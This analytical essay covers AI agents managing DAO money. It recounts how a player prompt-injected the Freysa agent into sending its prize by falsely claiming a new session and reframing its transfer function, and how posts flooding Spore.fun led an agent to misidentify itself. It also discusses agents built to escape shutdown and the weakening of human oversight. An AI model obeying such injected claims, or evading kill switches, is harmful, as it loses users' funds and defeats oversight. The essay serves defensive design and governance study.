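In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a wallet and told it never to release the money. They charged the public a rising fee to try to persuade it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, one player wrote that a new session had begun and that the agent's function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered a $100 contribution. Freysa called the function and sent the player everything it had, 13.19 ETH or about $47,000.

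The money was a prize, so taking it was not theft. But the developers relied on a written instruction when they could have set a limit in the wallet's smart contract. If the contract had capped payments at 1 ETH a day, the same message would have won only 1 ETH.

The theft from aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, worked differently. In March 2025 an attacker broke into its control panel and queued two messages that made it send away 55.5 ETH, about $106,000. Its developer said that nobody had manipulated the AI itself. An agent without a control panel would not have had this weakness, but it could still have fallen for the trick that worked on Freysa. (Neither wallet was a DAO's treasury.)

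### The case for removing human approval

Some developers want to take people out of the process altogether. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, set out a path to this in three steps, using a method called Question–Option–Criteria. The question is usually whether to approve a proposal, and the options are yes and no. The DAO chooses criteria, such as cost or security, and gives each one a weight. Evaluators then score how well each option meets each criterion, from 0 to 100. The total for option *k* is

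*S*(*k*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *e*(*k*, *j*)

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *e*(*k*, *j*) is the option's score on it. The option with the higher total wins. The steps differ in who does the scoring and who decides:

1. Members score the proposal themselves, and the scores decide the result.
2. AI agents score it, each imitating a group with a stake in the decision, such as users or technical experts. Members see the result and make the decision.
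3. The agents score it, and their total is the decision. Nobody reviews it.

Jansen and Verdot argue that the last step would bring "real-time, scalable, and unbiased governance", which they consider most useful where decisions are urgent or few people take part. Agents would apply the same criteria every time. A report on each decision would give the score for each criterion, so rejected applicants would know what to improve, which they can't learn from a vote count. Members would still set the criteria and weights. On this view, once people have made these choices about values, they have little reason to repeat the work for every invoice.

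The method has a weakness when money is at stake. Suppose the weights are 50 for benefit, 30 for feasibility and 20 for security. If yes scores 80, 70 and 10 on these criteria, and no scores 40, 50 and 90, yes wins by 6,300 to 5,300 despite its very low security score. A DAO that considers some risks unacceptable needs a separate rule to exclude them. To defend against manipulation, the system can also discard scores that are far from the average. If nine evaluators give a payment 80 for security and the tenth, who has found a bug, gives it 10, this defence would probably discard the only useful score.

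Jansen and Verdot built the scoring system and ran it on 102 past decisions of one organisation, PowerDAO, with three OpenAI models. They also calculated a cost for each model, counting 1 for every proposal that the AI rejected and the DAO had approved, and 10 for the reverse. PowerDAO approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so it is easy to add what two trivial rules would have scored:

| Decision-maker | Agreement with PowerDAO | Cost |
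|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 67% | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 76 |
| Approve everything | 69% | 320 |
| Reject everything | 31% | 70 |

Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5's caution may be preferable where wrong approvals are costly. But by their own measure, rejecting every proposal would have been slightly better than following GPT-5, and approving every proposal would have agreed with the DAO more often than any of the models did. PowerDAO had approved 24 of the 27 proposals that GPT-5 approved, so GPT-5 was not choosing at random, but the test cannot show whether its 46 extra rejections were wise.

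Everything beyond this scoring test is a proposal. Jansen and Verdot report no live use of any of the three steps, and they did not check the simulated groups against real ones. They acknowledge that decisions made without human deliberation raise questions of oversight and legitimacy.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

A few developers have gone further than QOC DAO in practice by running agents on secure hardware that keeps even the developers out. The same kind of hardware can prove which model ran. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and analysed ten public talks. The main motive they found was distrust of people. Cryptocurrency founders sometimes sell all their tokens and disappear, and one developer said investors trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans". Another pointed out that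 nobody has to get up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

The same design makes a bad agent hard to stop. A kill switch gives somebody control, which the developers wanted to avoid, but without one they have to trust a language model that can make things up or be tricked. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, adversaries flooded one agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent wrongly identified itself as the token's owner.

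Spore.fun's developers added a kill switch. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running the agent. This needs no human decision, but it depends on the token's popularity, so an agent that was cheating people while its token rose in price would keep running.

Hu and colleagues interviewed mostly builders, so their study is better evidence of what builders want than of how often these agents go wrong. Several interviewees thought full independence was still some way off. One said most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

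Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that AI on decentralised infrastructure can fall into a "governance vacuum" made up of two gaps. In the accountability gap, nobody can identify a person or organisation to hold responsible. In the incapacitation gap, the responsible person may be known but cannot alter or stop the system. Either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation, which depends on someone being able to change the system when told to. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, similarly writes that regulators assume they can identify those responsible, compel them to obey and act within a defined territory.

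Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, which does not use AI. It is a set of smart contracts that mixes people's deposits to hide where the money came from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running.

Hu and Rong rightly conclude that punishment had "no causal purchase on the running code", but they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied with them. A rogue agent that needs exchanges, data and computing power from other businesses would be open to the same kind of pressure.

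A DAO can use an AI agent without creating either gap. Hu and Rong place DAOs in the middle of their range because members can still collectively override the system. Much depends on who controls the wallet. The DAO can withdraw the agent's permission to spend if the money stays in a wallet the DAO controls. But if it sends the money to a wallet whose only key is sealed inside the agent's hardware, it creates the incapacitation gap, and members can't recover the money with a later vote.

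For agents outside anyone's control, Hu and Rong look to rules built into blockchains. One draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, would give agents a registered identity and a public reputation. Another, ERC-8183, would withhold payment until an evaluator confirmed the agent's work. Hu and Rong admit that these standards cover only agents that use them and that others can move elsewhere. Registration also gives an agent a track record but does not necessarily identify a person to sue, and an evaluator that is another AI may make the same mistakes as the agent. Benedict would require public records and a switch that regulators could use in an emergency. But a DAO's members may live in dozens of countries, so it is unclear which country's regulator should control the switch.

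### Limits that a DAO can set

Within a DAO, the practical question is how much an agent can do before somebody has a chance to intervene. Most of the available limits already exist for human treasurers:

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | One error or theft emptying the treasury | Repeated losses below the cap |
| Timelock | A bad payment going through before anyone can see it | Bad payments that nobody looks at |
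| Veto | A payment that a guardian recognises as bad | Whatever the guardians miss, and good payments they block |
| Several signers | A deceived agent or a single stolen key moving money alone | Signers who collude or rely on the same faulty summary |
| Escalation of large decisions | The agent deciding the biggest matters by itself | Small decisions, and large ones split into small ones |

These limits are reliable only if a smart contract enforces them, as Freysa's developers found. Escalation is especially easy to get wrong, because an agent that escalates only when its confidence is low won't escalate a payment that a fraudster has convinced it is legitimate. A dollar threshold is cruder but doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

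If nobody responds, a payment subject to a veto goes through, while a payment that needs signatures waits, even if the same people hold both powers. DAOs with low participation should therefore be wary of relying on vetoes for large sums.

How well a daily spending cap limits losses depends on how quickly the DAO reacts. If an agent can spend at most *r* a day and the DAO takes *t* days to notice a problem and cut it off, the loss is at most about *r* × *t*. At ENS, where a binding vote and its timelock take nine days, an agent with a cap of $5,000 a day could lose another $45,000 while the DAO was voting to stop it. It makes sense to let a small group, or even one guardian, suspend the agent at once. A mistaken suspension delays some payments but leaves the money in place.

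A spending cap doesn't limit the damage an agent can do by changing settings. Suppose an agent at a lending service can decide how much customers may borrow against $100 of collateral. If it raises the figure from $75 to $120, customers can borrow more than their collateral is worth and never repay, even though the agent itself has made no payments. A DAO could keep the figure between $70 and $80 and limit changes to $1 a week. It could also let the agent reduce risk immediately but make it wait before increasing risk, because a timelock on every change would delay urgent repairs.

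### One payment, step by step

Suppose a DAO lets an agent pay its running costs from a separate wallet, under these rules:

- The agent can pay up to $5,000 at a time by itself, and up to $10,000 a week in total.
- Larger payments need three of five signers.
- Payments above $50,000 need a vote of the token holders.
- Every payment waits 48 hours, during which any of three guardians can cancel it.

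A firm called Birch invoices the DAO $18,000 for checking its code. The agent compares the invoice with the contract and drafts the payment. Because the amount is over $5,000, the wallet's software won't release it on the agent's signature, and the request goes to the signers. Three of them read Birch's report, phone the firm to confirm its wallet address, and sign. The payment then waits 48 hours in public view. Nobody objects, and the smart contract sends the money.

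Suppose a thief sends a forged invoice in Birch's name with a different wallet address. The phone call exposes it, so the thief sends four invoices of $4,500 in the names of small contractors, and the agent accepts them. Two go through, for a total of $9,000, unless a guardian cancels them in time. The weekly cap blocks the other two. If nobody notices, the thief can take $9,000 each week, or $27,000 over three weeks. A list of approved recipients would have prevented this, but then people would have to approve every new contractor.

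None of the rules would help if Birch were genuine but did poor work. They limit how much money can be misdirected, but the quality of the DAO's decisions still depends on whoever makes them.

### When there is too much to approve

The signers in this example had one invoice to check. An agent could produce 200 payments a day, which would take almost 17 hours to review at five minutes each. Two reviewers with two hours each could check 48 of them properly, or spend a little over a minute on each of the 200. If they sign everything anyway, the payments are in practice fully automated, despite the formal human approval. Members could also approve without proper checks in the second step of QOC DAO, where they decide after seeing the agents' recommendation. Habermolt's users likewise rarely corrected their agents.

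Adding signers helps less if they all take the same shortcut, as with voters who share a model. If five signers each overlook a bad payment 30% of the time and check independently, at least three of them miss it about 16% of the time. If all five instead rely on one AI summary that misses bad payments 30% of the time, that figure rises to 30%.

Reviewers with limited time do better to check every large payment and a random sample of the rest. If they check 24% of small payments, they have a 24% chance of seeing a single bad one, but a 94% chance of seeing at least one of ten bad ones. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a recurring fault than a single theft, so the cap has to limit how much one theft can take. The DAO should draw the sample before the payments go out, since finding a theft afterwards rarely brings the money back.

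A DAO can also test whether its approval process still works by adding a few harmless fake invoices with obvious faults. If the signers approve most of them, their signatures provide little protection. The DAO could then give signers fewer decisions, for example by having them approve a monthly budget for each contractor, or admit that it has automated small payments and set the cap accordingly.

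Keeping people in the process only as a formality may be worse than removing them, because it misleads everyone about who is in control. Hu and Rong discuss Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Someone who signs 200 payments a day for an agent is in that position.

### Who is legally liable

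Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. Someone who loses money through a DAO's agent has to look for the people behind it, such as its operator or the DAO's members.

US courts may treat a DAO with no registered legal form as a general partnership, which is an association of people who carry on a business together for profit. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts, so the DAO's members are at greater financial risk than many of them realise.

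Sarcuni v. bZx DAO is the closest case to an agent losing its keys. In 2021 a thief tricked a developer of bZx, a trading and lending service, and used the developer's keys to take about $55 million. Customers who had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal court in California let that claim proceed, including against two investment firms that held tokens. The court found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of governance tokens were partners.

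A US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, over illegal trading services. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the court ruled by default that a DAO could be a "person" under the relevant law. It ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and close its website. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted.

In Samuels v. Lido DAO, an investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued over its sale. In November 2024 another California court found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership and that three large investment firms were partners, because they had allegedly helped run it. The court dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the investor had not shown that it was involved.

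None of these cases involved an AI agent. Two decided only that a claim could go ahead, and the Ooki ruling did not settle what individual members owe. The cases still matter for AI delegates because, if voting makes a token holder a member, a personal agent that votes on every proposal might make its owner liable for decisions the owner never read, though no court has decided this.

A developer told Hu and colleagues that the team was legally responsible for its agent because it controlled whether the agent kept running. If control brings liability, developers have a reason to give up control, which makes a harmful agent harder to stop. The CFTC similarly accused Ooki's founders of handing their business to a DAO to put it beyond enforcement. The founders still paid $250,000 to settle. Pertsev was imprisoned even though he could no longer change Tornado Cash's core contracts. Courts can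 consider what people did when they launched a system as well as what they can do now.

DAOs can protect their members by registering. Since 2024, for example, Wyoming has let DAOs with at least 100 members form a type of nonprofit association whose members don't owe its debts just because they belong to it. Victims can then claim from the DAO's treasury, or from individuals who were personally at fault. A DAO could also require an agent's operator to give a legal name and leave a deposit, with the amount based on the agent's spending limits. In the example with the forged invoices, $30,000 would cover the most that the agent could lose by itself in three weeks.

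### Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies

Delaware is considering a law that would give people harmed by an AI agent a specific company to sue. It concerns companies run by AI and does not mention DAOs. The idea came out of work by the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), which was preparing a "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised trial with some rules suspended) for AI agents in corporate governance. The founder of Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State presented the plan to the public in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

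The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would be managed by an AI agent and have exactly one owner, called its member. The company could sue and be sued, and do any lawful business except banking. Each trial could last up to 24 months.

The draft addresses both of the gaps Hu and Rong identify. An applicant would have to name a contact person and swear that it was technically able to shut the agent down. The Secretary of State could suspend a trial immediately and order the company to dissolve. These decisions could be appealed to the committee that runs the sandbox, but not to a court. A sworn statement is weaker evidence than a test, though, and the draft doesn't expressly require applicants to demonstrate the shutdown.

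Before doing business with anyone, the company would have to disclose who owns it, that the owner is protected from liability, when the trial ends and where to complain. The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action, which the state could inspect but the public could not. The draft exempts what companies submit to the sandbox from Delaware's public records law, although the committee would have to publish a final report. By contrast, anyone can see a DAO's payments on the blockchain, even if they can't see the reasons for them.

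The owner would generally not be liable for what the AI does if the company had enough capital at the time. This protection would not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intends whatever a sensible person would have foreseen, so a company could not escape a claim by arguing that software has no intentions.

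The extent of the protection is not entirely clear. Suppose a company with $100,000 causes $2 million of damage. Under one section, the company's debts are its own. Another requires the owner to keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and allows creditors to enforce this. Read literally, the second rule could make the owner pay much of what the first spares them, and a court would have to reconcile the two.

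Critics mostly think owners would get too much protection. The law professor Andrew Baker called the liability shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Supporters reply that a legal identity would make an agent's actions traceable and give victims someone to claim against. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything an ordinary company can. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states may do.

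Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the proposal was still a draft in late November and had not been introduced in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expected it to be introduced in 2027.

Even if it passes, it would fit DAOs badly. An AIC can have only one owner, so thousands of token holders could not share ownership of one. A DAO that already had a Delaware company might be able to make that company the owner and have the AIC handle its payments. The AIC would then answer for the agent's mistakes with its own capital, but the token holders' liability for the DAO's other decisions would not change.
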